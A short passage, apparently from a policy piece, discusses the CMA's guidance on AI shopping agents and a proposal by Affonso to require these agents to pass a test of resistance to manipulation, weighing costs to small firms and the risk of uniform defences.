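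These rules give operators a reason to test their agents and repair them quickly, but the CMA's guidance sets no standard for how well an agent must resist manipulation. Affonso suggests requiring commercial shopping agents to pass a test of this resistance. This would put pressure on careless operators, including dominant ones whose users have no alternative. But a costly test could drive out small companies, and if every agent had to pass the same one, their makers might all adopt the same defence. A regulator could limit both problems by paying for part of the testing, changing the test regularly and judging agents on their results without prescribing a particular defence.
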